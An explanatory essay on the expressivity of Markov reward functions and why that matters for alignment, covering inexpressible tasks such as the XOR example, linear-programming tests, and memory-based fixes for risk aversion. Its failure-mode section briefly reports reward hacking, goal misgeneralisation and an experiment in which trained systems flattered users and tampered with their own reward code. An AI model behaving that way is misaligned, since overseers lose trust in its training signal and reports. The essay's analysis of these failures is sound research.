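# Do the limits of Markov rewards matter for alignment, compared with badly specified rewards?

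## What a reward function is, and three ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. After each action, the system, or agent, receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total reward. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots and game-playing programs, and AI companies use it to refine large language models that have already learned to predict text.

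A designer uses a reward function to convey a task to an AI agent. This can fail in three ways, all of which matter to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The first is a mathematical limit, because some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function of the standard kind. The other two are more ordinary errors that can occur even when a suitable reward function exists. The designer may choose the wrong numbers, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right ones.

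### States, policies and rewards

A robot that carries parcels through an office building can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* describes the robot's situation at one moment, such as where it is, how much charge it has left, and whether it is holding a parcel. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as rolling forward or calling the lift. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after the robot takes a given action in a given state. A *policy* is the rule for choosing the robot's action in each state, and it can involve chance. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

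These parts, together with a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A *Markov reward function* likewise assigns a number to each step using only the current state, the action and (where used) the next state. A *history-based reward* can depend on everything that has happened so far. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for studying Markov rewards. They match how economists and biologists attach immediate worth to a state of affairs, and they are standard in reinforcement learning. History-based rewards are also hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026)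 adds that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time and underlies many planning and learning algorithms.

The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The *return* of one run is the discounted total,

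$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Since chance may enter through the transitions or the policy, the quantity that the agent maximises is the *expected return* $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over all the runs that policy $\pi$ might produce. A policy with the highest possible expected return is optimal. But $J$ does more than pick a winner. It ranks every policy against every other, the bad ones included, and this ranking is the *policy ordering*.

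The individual numbers have no meaning apart from that ranking. In a task that never ends, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises every policy's expected return by $5/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking doesn't change. Abel and Ho therefore compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and say that two reward functions mean the same thing when they represent the same preferences over behaviour.

### Expected return as a weighted sum

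There is another way to write the expected return, and many results about Markov rewards come out of it. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how much discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Now take the expected return, written out step by step, and change the order of the sums:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

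The middle expression adds up the rewards moment by moment over the run. The expression on the right multiplies each state-action pair's reward by the time spent on that pair, then adds up the results. (If the reward also depends on the next state, $R(s,a)$ stands for its average over the possible next states.) This regrouping works because $R(s,a)$ is the same number every time the pair occurs. A history-based reward could differ between occurrences of the same pair, so there would be no single number to factor out of the sum.

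The entries of $\eta^{\pi}$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, multiplies them by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1 and can be read as shares of discounted time. This factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change how policies rank. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot spends 30% of its discounted time recharging, at a reward of −1 per step, recharging contributes $10 \times 0.3 \times (-1) = -3$ to its expected return, regardless of when in the run those steps occur.

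So the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, a distinction that *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) draws explicitly. Suppose the robot must turn left at two junctions in a row to earn a reward of 1, and turns left at each with probability $p$. Without discounting, its expected return is $p^2$, so raising $p$ from 0.5 to 1 quadruples it. But $p^2$ is also the probability that the robot reaches the second junction and turns left there, which is an entry in the occupancy measure. The nonlinearity comes entirely from the step from policy to occupancy, and the reward then multiplies that entry by a constant.

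Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, which restricts what a Markov reward can favour. If the robot tosses a fair coin before a run and follows policy A on heads and policy B on tails, its occupancy measure is halfway between those of A and B, so its expected return is also halfway between theirs. No Markov reward can therefore score this mixture above both A and B, or below both.

This mixed policy has to remember the coin toss, but memory doesn't let a policy achieve a higher expected return under a Markov reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to turn any policy, however much of the past it uses, into a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure. In state $s$, the new policy picks action $a$ with probability equal to the time the original spends on $(s,a)$ divided by all the time it spends in $s$. Because their occupancy measures are the same,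 the two policies have the same expected return under every Markov reward.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same facts geometrically. If there are finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. A reward function gives a direction in that space, and a policy is optimal if its occupancy measure lies furthest in that direction. A corner is always among the furthest points, so at least one optimal policy is always deterministic, though other policies can tie with it.

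### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. This is now called the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains its importance by combining it with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both statements are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

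*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* distinguishes two readings of Sutton's hypothesis. In the milder reading, it is advice to focus research on problems with a single objective because that will bring the fastest progress. In the stricter reading, it is the claim that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve.

Alignment researchers have reason to care about the strict reading because it implies that a correct reward function exists for anything a designer might want, so specifying a task means finding that function. If the strict reading is false, some intentions have no correct reward function, and neither more careful engineering nor more human feedback will help. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which Skalse and Abate presented at a workshop on machine-learning safety, argues against the strict reading.

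Whether the reward hypothesis holds depends heavily on which rewards one allows. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries among histories and assume that these satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, which guarantees a utility function over histories. One can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. The rewards of a whole run add up to the utility of its final history, so the hypothesis holds almost trivially. But computing such a reward may require remembering the whole history, which a real agent or supervisor may not be able to do. Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to guarantee a Markov reward. The dispute is therefore about Markov rewards, and the claim that no reward can express a task nearly always means that no Markov reward can express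 it.

### Three failures

Abel and colleagues describe the designer's work with two characters. Alice has a task in mind and translates it into a reward function, and Bob, the agent, learns from the rewards. This account separates defining the task from choosing a signal to convey it to Bob, and Alice may know things about the environment that Bob cannot perceive. The process can fail because no reward function expresses the task, because Alice translates the task badly, or because Bob learns badly from a good reward function.

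The task may be *inexpressible*, meaning that no Markov reward fits it. A reward fits a task in the weak sense if it makes the required policies optimal, and in the strong sense if it reproduces the required ordering of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any single memoryless, deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, so the problem hardly arises if a task is defined as one such policy. They prefer the strong sense because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Even in the weak sense, a task can be inexpressible if several policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always keep moving in one direction, no matter which, when the state records only its position.

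*Misspecification* means that a fitting reward exists, but the designer wrote a different one, or an algorithm learned a different one from human feedback. It is hard to assign a value to everything that matters, and Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and co-authors about the trouble of putting a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. An algorithm can learn the reward from people instead, but Karwowski and colleagues point out that the right data can be hard to collect and interpret, and that a learned reward that is accurate on its training data may mislead once an agent starts optimising against it. They conclude that in practice it is often better to treat the reward as a proxy for the true objective than as the objective itself. When an agent raises this *proxy reward* in a way that lowers performance on the true objective, researchers call it reward hacking.

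In a *learning failure*, the reward ranks behaviour correctly, but training does not produce the behaviour it ranks highest. Sometimes the agent is not good enough yet. A reward also has to guide the agent while it learns, and one that defines the task perfectly can be nearly useless as a guide. The more worrying kind of learning failure is *goal misgeneralisation*, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines as an agent competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to earn good results in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known toy example, in which an agent in a video game receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. In training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end of the level even though the reward was correct.

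These categories are not quite standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists two sources of misalignment, specification gaming (the agent exploits a flawed specification) and goal misgeneralisation, and has no separate entry for tasks that no reward can express. The omission is understandable, because a designer who faces an inexpressible task will still write some reward, and to an observer the wrong reward will look like any other flawed specification. But a better Markov reward would have helped if the problem was misspecification, whereas even the best one falls short if the task is inexpressible.

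The same work attributes goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified goal, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well but differ on new data. On that view, the coin game is also poorly specified. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The coin reward is correct in every level, including new ones, but the agent trained on too narrow a set of levels, so "learning failure" seems the better name. If a learned reward model scores the training examples correctly but new situations wrongly, however, the reward itself is wrong, so the failure is misspecification.

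A single system can have both problems. In an experiment that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses as an illustration, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained AI systems in environments that left room for small exploits, such as telling users what they want to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward function.

### A robot with two routes

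The parcel robot now carries fragile parcels and can take either of two routes to the customer. The numbers here are invented. The slow route has a value of 6 and no expected breakages. The fast route has a value of 10 and 0.2 expected breakages, or one broken parcel in every five runs on average. These values are expected returns from the delivery reward, which doesn't count breakages. The operator wants as much value as possible while keeping expected breakages per run to at most 0.1. The robot chooses its route at the start of each run, and its policy may choose randomly.

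The operator could include the requirement in the reward by subtracting a penalty for every broken parcel, or leave the reward alone and state the limit separately, as a constraint. Even with two routes and four numbers, it is harder than it looks to tell whether any penalty has the same effect as the limit.

The designer of this robot's task first has to ask whether any Markov reward expresses the task, and in which sense. If none does, the next question is whether the designer can change the state, the kind of reward, or the form of the objective. The designer also has to decide whether a safety requirement such as the breakage limit should be a constraint regardless, and whether constraints hold up in training. Once the reward is written, the designer has to check whether it ranks behaviour as they would and, after training, whether the agent has learned what the reward ranks highest.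 If parcels still break, the designer has to work out which of these steps went wrong.

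## Testing whether any Markov reward can express the task

Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends largely on what the designer counts as a task. If the task is to follow one deterministic policy, a Markov reward can always express it. The designer can give a reward of 0 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action. Following the policy then earns a total of 0 and any departure makes the total negative, so the policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate use this construction in an appendix. The impossibility results concern tasks that require more than making one such policy optimal.

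Abel and colleagues study three richer kinds of task. A *set of acceptable policies* lists the deterministic policies the designer would accept, and all others count as bad. A *partial ordering of policies* ranks some policies as better than, worse than or equal to others, and can leave other pairs uncompared. A *partial ordering of trajectories* does the same for individual runs of a fixed length. For example, a designer could ask an agent to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty. A reward expresses such a task if the expected returns of policies from the start state, or the discounted returns of trajectories, agree with all of the designer's judgements.

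### Is an ordering too much to ask?

Abel and colleagues motivate the richer tasks with a textbook grid world that has one goal cell and one fire cell. The instruction to reach the goal as quickly as possible identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, share Skalse and Abate's worry that training seldom finds the best policy, but draw a more cautious conclusion. They argue that when finding an optimal policy is infeasible, a reward that ranks policies correctly is more likely to be an effective training signal than one that only gets the optimal policy right.

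The parcel robot suggests that this is right. Suppose its designer gives a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for anything else. A wrong turn then gets −1, and so does driving off the top of a staircase. Ignoring discounting, a half-trained robot that takes two wrong turns per run scores lower than one that navigates perfectly until it falls down the stairs. The reward has the correct optimum, but training that stops early could still produce the robot that falls.

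The same reason does not quite justify demanding a complete ordering, because a reward that misranks two policies does no harm if training never comes near either of them. Skalse and Abate reply that only the right ordering ensures correct comparisons *robustly*, which is fair when nobody can predict what training will produce. But designers usually know something about the likely mistakes, and few have an opinion on every pair of policies. A partial ordering that covers the likely and the dangerous mistakes is closer to what a designer needs. It is also easier to express, since each omitted comparison removes a condition on the reward. So a proof that no Markov reward yields some complete ordering does not rule out a usable Markov reward.

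### How good policies bring bad ones with them

For sets of policies, Skalse and Abate give a test that needs no computation. A set contains exactly the optimal policies of some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a list of permitted actions so that the set consists of all the policies that take only permitted actions in every state, and no others.

One direction of the proof is the construction from before, with a reward of 0 for actions on the menu and −1 for the rest. The other direction uses the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. All optimal policies share the same $Q^*$, and a policy is optimal when it always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. The actions that tie for highest in a state are that state's menu. (States that a policy never reaches complicate this.)

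The task "always move in the same direction" fails the test. Abel and colleagues express it as a set of four policies on a grid: always left, always right, always up and always down. The four policies choose different directions in every cell, so a reward that makes them all optimal must make all four directions optimal everywhere. A robot that zigzags would then be optimal too, and the reward could not rule it out.

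The smallest example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The policy $\pi_{12}$ takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$, and the other three policies are named the same way. The designer accepts only $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, so the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

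To see why no Markov reward works, suppose for simplicity that the agent starts in $s_0$ and alternates between the states whatever it does. It spends discounted time $w_0 = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$ in $s_0$ and $w_1 = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ in $s_1$, so

$$J(\pi_{ij}) = w_0\,R(s_0,a_i) + w_1\,R(s_1,a_j).$$

Now add the returns of the two good policies, and separately those of the two bad ones. Each sum contains every one of the four rewards exactly once, with the same weights, which gives

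$$J(\pi_{12}) + J(\pi_{21}) = J(\pi_{11}) + J(\pi_{22}).$$

If both good policies are optimal, with return $J^*$, the left side is $2J^*$. No policy has a return above $J^*$, so the right side can equal $2J^*$ only if both bad policies are optimal too.

When actions affect where the agent goes next, this equation may not hold, but the menu argument still does. Both actions must be on the menu in both states, so all four policies qualify. Abel and colleagues state that the example stays inexpressible for every choice of transition function or discount factor. Ranking the good pair above the bad pair turns the same example into their inexpressible policy ordering. It also gives their inexpressible trajectory ordering, where the same addition works on runs of two steps. Together these cases prove their Theorem 4.1, which says that for each of the three kinds of task, there is some environment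 and some task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restate the result for acceptable sets as holding in *any* finite environment, which is slightly too strong, because in an environment with a single state every set of actions is a menu.

The XOR task is inexpressible because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another. Although the task looks artificial, this kind of dependence is easy to find elsewhere. For example, a parcel robot may be allowed to keep to the left or to the right in corridors, provided it keeps to the same side in all of them.

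### Exactly optimal, or only better than the rest

Abel and colleagues distinguish two ways for a reward to express a set of acceptable policies. Under the stricter criterion, every acceptable policy must be optimal and all others must be worse. Under the looser one, acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

Suppose that in the two-state environment the designer accepts every policy except $\pi_{22}$. The strict criterion fails, because if the three good policies have equal returns, the equation above gives $\pi_{22}$ the same return. The looser criterion can be met with a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are then 10 for $\pi_{11}$, about 5.3 for $\pi_{12}$, about 4.7 for $\pi_{21}$ and 0 for $\pi_{22}$. Abel and colleagues describe the good policies as near-optimal, but their definition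 doesn't limit how far their returns can fall below the optimum, and here the worst good policy gets less than half the return of the best. If the designer is indifferent among the three, this reward doesn't express that. For many purposes this doesn't matter, since an agent that learns any of them has done the task.

The XOR task fails even the looser criterion. The two good policies' returns have the same sum as the two bad policies' returns, so the good policies cannot both score higher than both bad ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the general condition in terms of occupancy measures. A single reward with a cut-off score separates the good policies from the bad if and only if no mixture of the good occupancy measures equals a mixture of the bad ones. The alternating XOR environment violates this condition because an even mixture of the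 good pair has the same occupancy measure as an even mixture of the bad pair. Miura also lets the designer leave some policies unjudged, which makes the condition easier to meet.

Some failures are less serious than they appear. Abel and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent never reaches $s_1$ if it takes $a_2$ in $s_0$. The only acceptable policy is $\pi_{21}$, but no reward can place it above $\pi_{22}$, because the two differ only in $s_1$, which neither visits. A reward can still make $\pi_{21}$ optimal in a tie with $\pi_{22}$, which is consistent with the rule that any deterministic policy can be optimal. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies lead to the same distribution of outcomes, so their framework treats them as equally preferred. Miura excludes such tasks as inconsistent. Both responses seem right, because a designer who cares about what the agent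 does has no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

The same point weakens the "same direction" example. If the robot always starts in the same cell, away from the walls, and its moves never slip, its position shows which direction it chose. The designer could allow any move in the starting cell, only upward moves in the cells directly above it, only leftward moves in the cells directly to its left, and so on, with a penalty of 1 for any other move. The robot would then keep going in whichever direction it picked first. The listed set of four policies is still inexpressible, but only because of what those policies prescribe in cells the robot never visits. The task becomes a real problem for Markov rewards if the robot can start anywhere, because a robot in the middle of the grid could then have arrived from any side.

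### A test by linear programming

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that determine whether a task is expressible and, if it is, return a suitable reward. The algorithms use linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that maximize a linear quantity while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. It applies here because the environment and a policy fix the occupancy measure, so the rewards are the only unknowns in the expected return.

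For a set of acceptable policies, the obvious approach would compare every good policy with every bad one. That is hopeless in all but tiny environments. With 20 states and 4 actions there are $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion. The algorithm instead looks only at the *fringe*, the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. In that environment a single good policy has $20 \times 3 = 60$ such neighbours. (The paper's stated bound on the fringe, one neighbour per action for each good policy, leaves out the number of states, but the fringe remains small either way.)

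The algorithm first computes the occupancy measure of each good policy $g_0, g_1, \ldots$ and of each fringe policy $f$. Writing $R \cdot \eta$ for the sum of $R(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, it then looks for the rewards $R$ that make the margin $\epsilon$ as large as possible, subject to

$$R\cdot\eta^{g_i} = R\cdot\eta^{g_0} \quad \text{for every good policy } g_i,$$
$$R\cdot\eta^{f} + \epsilon \le R\cdot\eta^{g_0} \quad \text{for every fringe policy } f.$$

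The equalities give all the good policies the same value, and the inequalities keep each fringe policy at least $\epsilon$ below them. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these conditions with $\epsilon = 0$, so the algorithm checks whether any rewards satisfy them with a positive $\epsilon$. If so, it returns those rewards, and otherwise it reports that there are none. An implementation also needs a cap on the size of the rewards, because doubling them all doubles $\epsilon$. For the looser criterion, the designer drops the equalities and requires each good policy to have a higher value than each fringe policy.

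The constraints can ignore bad policies beyond the fringe because of a standard result about policy improvement: from any policy that isn't optimal, one can reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. If the rewards satisfy the constraints, an improving path from a good policy can't leave the good set, because it would have to pass through the fringe, where returns are lower. The optimal policy at the end of the path is therefore good. An improving path from any bad policy must enter the good set at some point, and the last policy before it enters is on the fringe. The bad policy's return is no higher than that fringe policy's, which is lower than that of every good policy.

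In the XOR task, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ make up the whole fringe. Adding their two inequalities gives $J(\pi_{11}) + J(\pi_{22}) + 2\epsilon \le 2J(\pi_{12})$. Since the good policies tie, the right side equals $J(\pi_{12}) + J(\pi_{21})$, which also equals $J(\pi_{11}) + J(\pi_{22})$. So $\epsilon$ cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports failure.

Orderings need no fringe. The designer writes one equality or inequality for each comparison, between policies or between trajectories, and solves the resulting program.

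If the algorithm finds no solution, no Markov reward expresses the task under this criterion, with this environment, discount factor and state description. An agent may still be able to do the task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithms to detect when the state representation is insufficient. For example, if the state recorded the robot's last move as well as its position, "keep going the same way" could be specified by listing the acceptable actions in each state.

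All three algorithms run in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the input, but the input can be enormous. An ordering of all deterministic policies in the 20-state environment contains about a trillion policies. Restricting the rewards to a fixed finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, also makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The designer must already know the transition function and be able to list the acceptable policies, but people often use reinforcement learning because they can do neither. The test is therefore more useful for checking, on a small model of a task, whether the structure of the requirement is the obstacle than as a routine step before training a large system.

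### One task in several environments

An agent may train in one environment and work in another, so the designer might want a single reward that expresses the task in both. To look for one, the designer can pool the linear program's constraints from each environment and solve them together. But Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

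Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove this with two environments in the paper's appendix. In both, the agent moves from the start to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and the task is to take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. In the first environment, $a_1$ keeps the agent where it is and $a_2$ moves it to the other state, so the task amounts to going to $s_1$ and staying there. In the second, the effects are swapped, so the task amounts to going to $s_2$ and staying there. The reward must be higher in $s_1$ for the first environment and higher in $s_2$ for the second.

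This proof assumes that the reward depends on the state alone. If it can also depend on the action, the conflict disappears, because a reward of 0 for the prescribed actions and −1 for the others works in both environments. The same holds for any task that consists of menus, since the menu reward does not depend on the transition function.

Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for richer rewards, and one is easy to construct for orderings. Suppose a designer ranks taking $a_1$ in both of two states as best, taking $a_2$ in both as worst, and taking $a_2$ only in the first state as exactly as bad as taking it only in the second. In one environment, the agent spends equal time in the two states whatever it does, so choosing $a_2$ over $a_1$ must reduce the reward by the same amount in each. In another, it spends twice as long in the first state as in the second, so the reduction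 must be twice as large in the second. No single reward on states and actions can meet both requirements.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice, the designer in their paper, must know exactly which environment the agent will be in. This seems too strong for sets of acceptable policies, at least when the reward can depend on the action. It is more convincing for orderings, where how much a mistake matters depends on how often the agent has the chance to make it in that environment.

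### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues ran the linear-programming test on random sets of policies to estimate how many of the sets are expressible. By default, each set contained two policies, and the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. They drew 200 sets for each data point and checked both the exact and the looser criterion. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set, and its "spread", which is roughly the number of states where the good policies disagree.

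In nearly all cases, Markov rewards could not express some of the policy sets. Clearly more sets were expressible under the looser criterion than under the exact one. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became more spread out. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends are probably specific to the environments they chose. They plot the shares but don't give the numbers.

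For the exact criterion, the menu test directly gives the share of policy sets that a Markov reward can express, provided that every state is reachable and the reward can depend on the action. Four states and three actions allow $3^4 = 81$ deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. A pair can be built from menus only if its two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. Among sets of three, only 108 of 85,320 qualify, about 0.13%. No set of five qualifies, because the size of a set built from menus is the product of the menu sizes, and menus of one, two or three actions never multiply to five. The menu requirement explains the effects of both set size and spread, since a set whose policies differ in several states must also include every recombination of their actions.

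Markov rewards can express an even smaller share of complete orderings. There are $81!$ ways to rank 81 policies without ties, a number with 121 digits. Each pair of policies divides the possible rewards into those that favour one and those that favour the other. Counting the regions these divisions can create shows that Markov rewards can express at most about $10^{21}$ of the rankings.

Abel and colleagues take their experiment as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not confined to manufactured corner cases. That is true for random sets of policies. But two random policies agree on the action in a given state only a third of the time and share no purpose, while the policies a person would accept usually resemble each other for a reason. Many ordinary requirements are already menus of allowed actions in each state. "Stay out of the server room" removes some actions in some states, and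 "take any of the shortest routes" leaves a free choice wherever two routes tie. The difficulty comes from requirements that link choices across states, such as keeping to one side of the corridor, and random sampling doesn't show how often people intend such requirements. Skalse and Abate instead start with kinds of task that people already care about: those with several objectives, an aversion to risk, or conditions on what must remain possible.

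## What to do when no Markov reward fits

When no Markov reward fits a task, the right fix depends on the reason. A robot that should keep to one side of the corridor only has to remember which side it chose. Memory doesn't solve the problem if the operator wants to limit average breakages. A robot that must always be able to get back to its charger has to know which doors lock behind it. The axioms Bowling and colleagues use to settle the reward hypothesis help distinguish these cases.

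### What a Markov reward assumes about preferences

The axioms describe a designer's preferences over lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to possible histories. *Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or considers them equally good. *Transitivity* means that a designer who prefers lottery A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under *independence*, a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is. Under *continuity*, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

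These are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which imply that every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$ and that a lottery is worth the average utility of its histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that an agent may need its entire past to choose its next action, because the utility can depend on the history in any way. They therefore add an axiom of *memorylessness*, under which the past never changes which of two futures is better. The utility can then be computed from only two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows.

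Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is a version of this in which the multiplier lies between 0 and 1 and so acts as a discount factor. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $A$ and $B$ be two ways for the run to continue afterwards. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Putting the same step in front of both continuations multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Now let $B$ be the empty history, which has utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the step on its own. The equation becomes

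$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

which is a Markov reward followed by a discounted future. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. Their result is a little more generous than the usual setting, because the discount can differ from step to step.

A preference that violates only the fifth axiom, such as the one behind the XOR task, still has a utility over histories, so a history-based reward can express it. A preference that violates independence or continuity has no such utility, so giving the agent more memory doesn't help. Requirements about what the agent *could* have done raise a separate problem, because a history records only what the agent did.

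### When the task needs memory

When no Markov reward fits because the state leaves out relevant history, the designer can add that history to the state, such as the side of the corridor that the robot chose. A *reward machine* does this more generally, using a small automaton that tracks a few features of the history and switches between reward functions based on them.

Risk aversion usually needs more memory. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the certain 5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

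For a single decision, the designer could replace each payoff with its square root, but this doesn't work over many steps. Suppose each delivery earns 1, without discounting. One delivery has utility 1, two have 1.41 and three have 1.73, so the first delivery adds 1 and the third adds 0.32. But the robot may have done the same thing in the same place both times, and a Markov reward would then have to be the same for both deliveries.

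Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that this is a general problem. If two Markov rewards use the same discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ rank all possible runs in the same order, then $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$. The designer can therefore only rescale or shift the returns, so no Markov reward turns a return into its square root, its logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility.

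Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on the discount. It does need some such condition. Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$ and three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. All later rewards total at most 0.33 when discounted to the current step, so the first step on which two runs earn different rewards decides which has the higher return. The same is true for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so both reward functions rank all runs identically, although neither set of returns is a stretched or shifted copy of the other. This matters little in practice, since designers usually set the discount to 0.9 or more.

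The square-root designer can fix this by adding the running total to the state. The reward for a delivery is then the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. (With discounting, the state also needs a clock.) Skalse and Abate mention that a Markov reward can express a nonlinear function of the return without this addition if the environment is a tree, where only one route leads to each end state. They set this case aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would not carry over to another one. That is a good objection to labelling end states by hand, but it doesn't apply to the running total, because an agent can add up its rewards in any environment.

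One common form of risk aversion needs even less. Let the utility of an undiscounted total $G$ be $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where $\alpha > 0$ sets the degree of caution. If the first step earns $r$ and the rest of the run earns $G'$, then

$$1 - e^{-\alpha (r + G')} = (1 - e^{-\alpha r}) + e^{-\alpha r}\,(1 - e^{-\alpha G'}).$$

This has the form of Bowling and colleagues' representation, with a reward of $1 - e^{-\alpha r}$ and a discount of $e^{-\alpha r}$. As long as rewards are not negative, a designer who lets the discount vary can express this preference without memory. The agent's past winnings multiply the value of every future by the same factor, so they never change which future is best.

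Other goals require a lot of memory. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) studies cautious agents whose objective depends on how often they visit each state during a run. The paper adds a running record of these visits to the state. Each possible history then has its own enlarged state, so the number of states grows combinatorially with the length of the run. Computing a policy for all of them in advance is usually infeasible, so the paper instead uses a tree search to plan from the current state.

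In one experiment, an agent has to explore a 10-by-10 grid as evenly as possible, but some squares can trap it. Each run gets a score, with lower scores for more even exploration. Over 128 runs, a nearly risk-neutral agent had an average score of 0.167 and a worst score of 0.93, while a very cautious agent had an average of 0.30 and a worst score of 0.48. So the method gives up some average performance to protect against bad runs, but this is a small grid with known dynamics.

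Safety-critical applications often use *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which scores a policy by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% of runs. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) examines what an agent has to remember to optimise CVaR. The agent can track its return so far, but planning then takes a lot of computation because the set of states is unbounded and continuous. It can instead track a risk level between 0 and 1, which is easier to divide into a grid. Many algorithms used the risk level until Hau and co-authors found in 2023 that the basic method can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand explain this failure and construct an environment where no single policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level the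 designer cares about.

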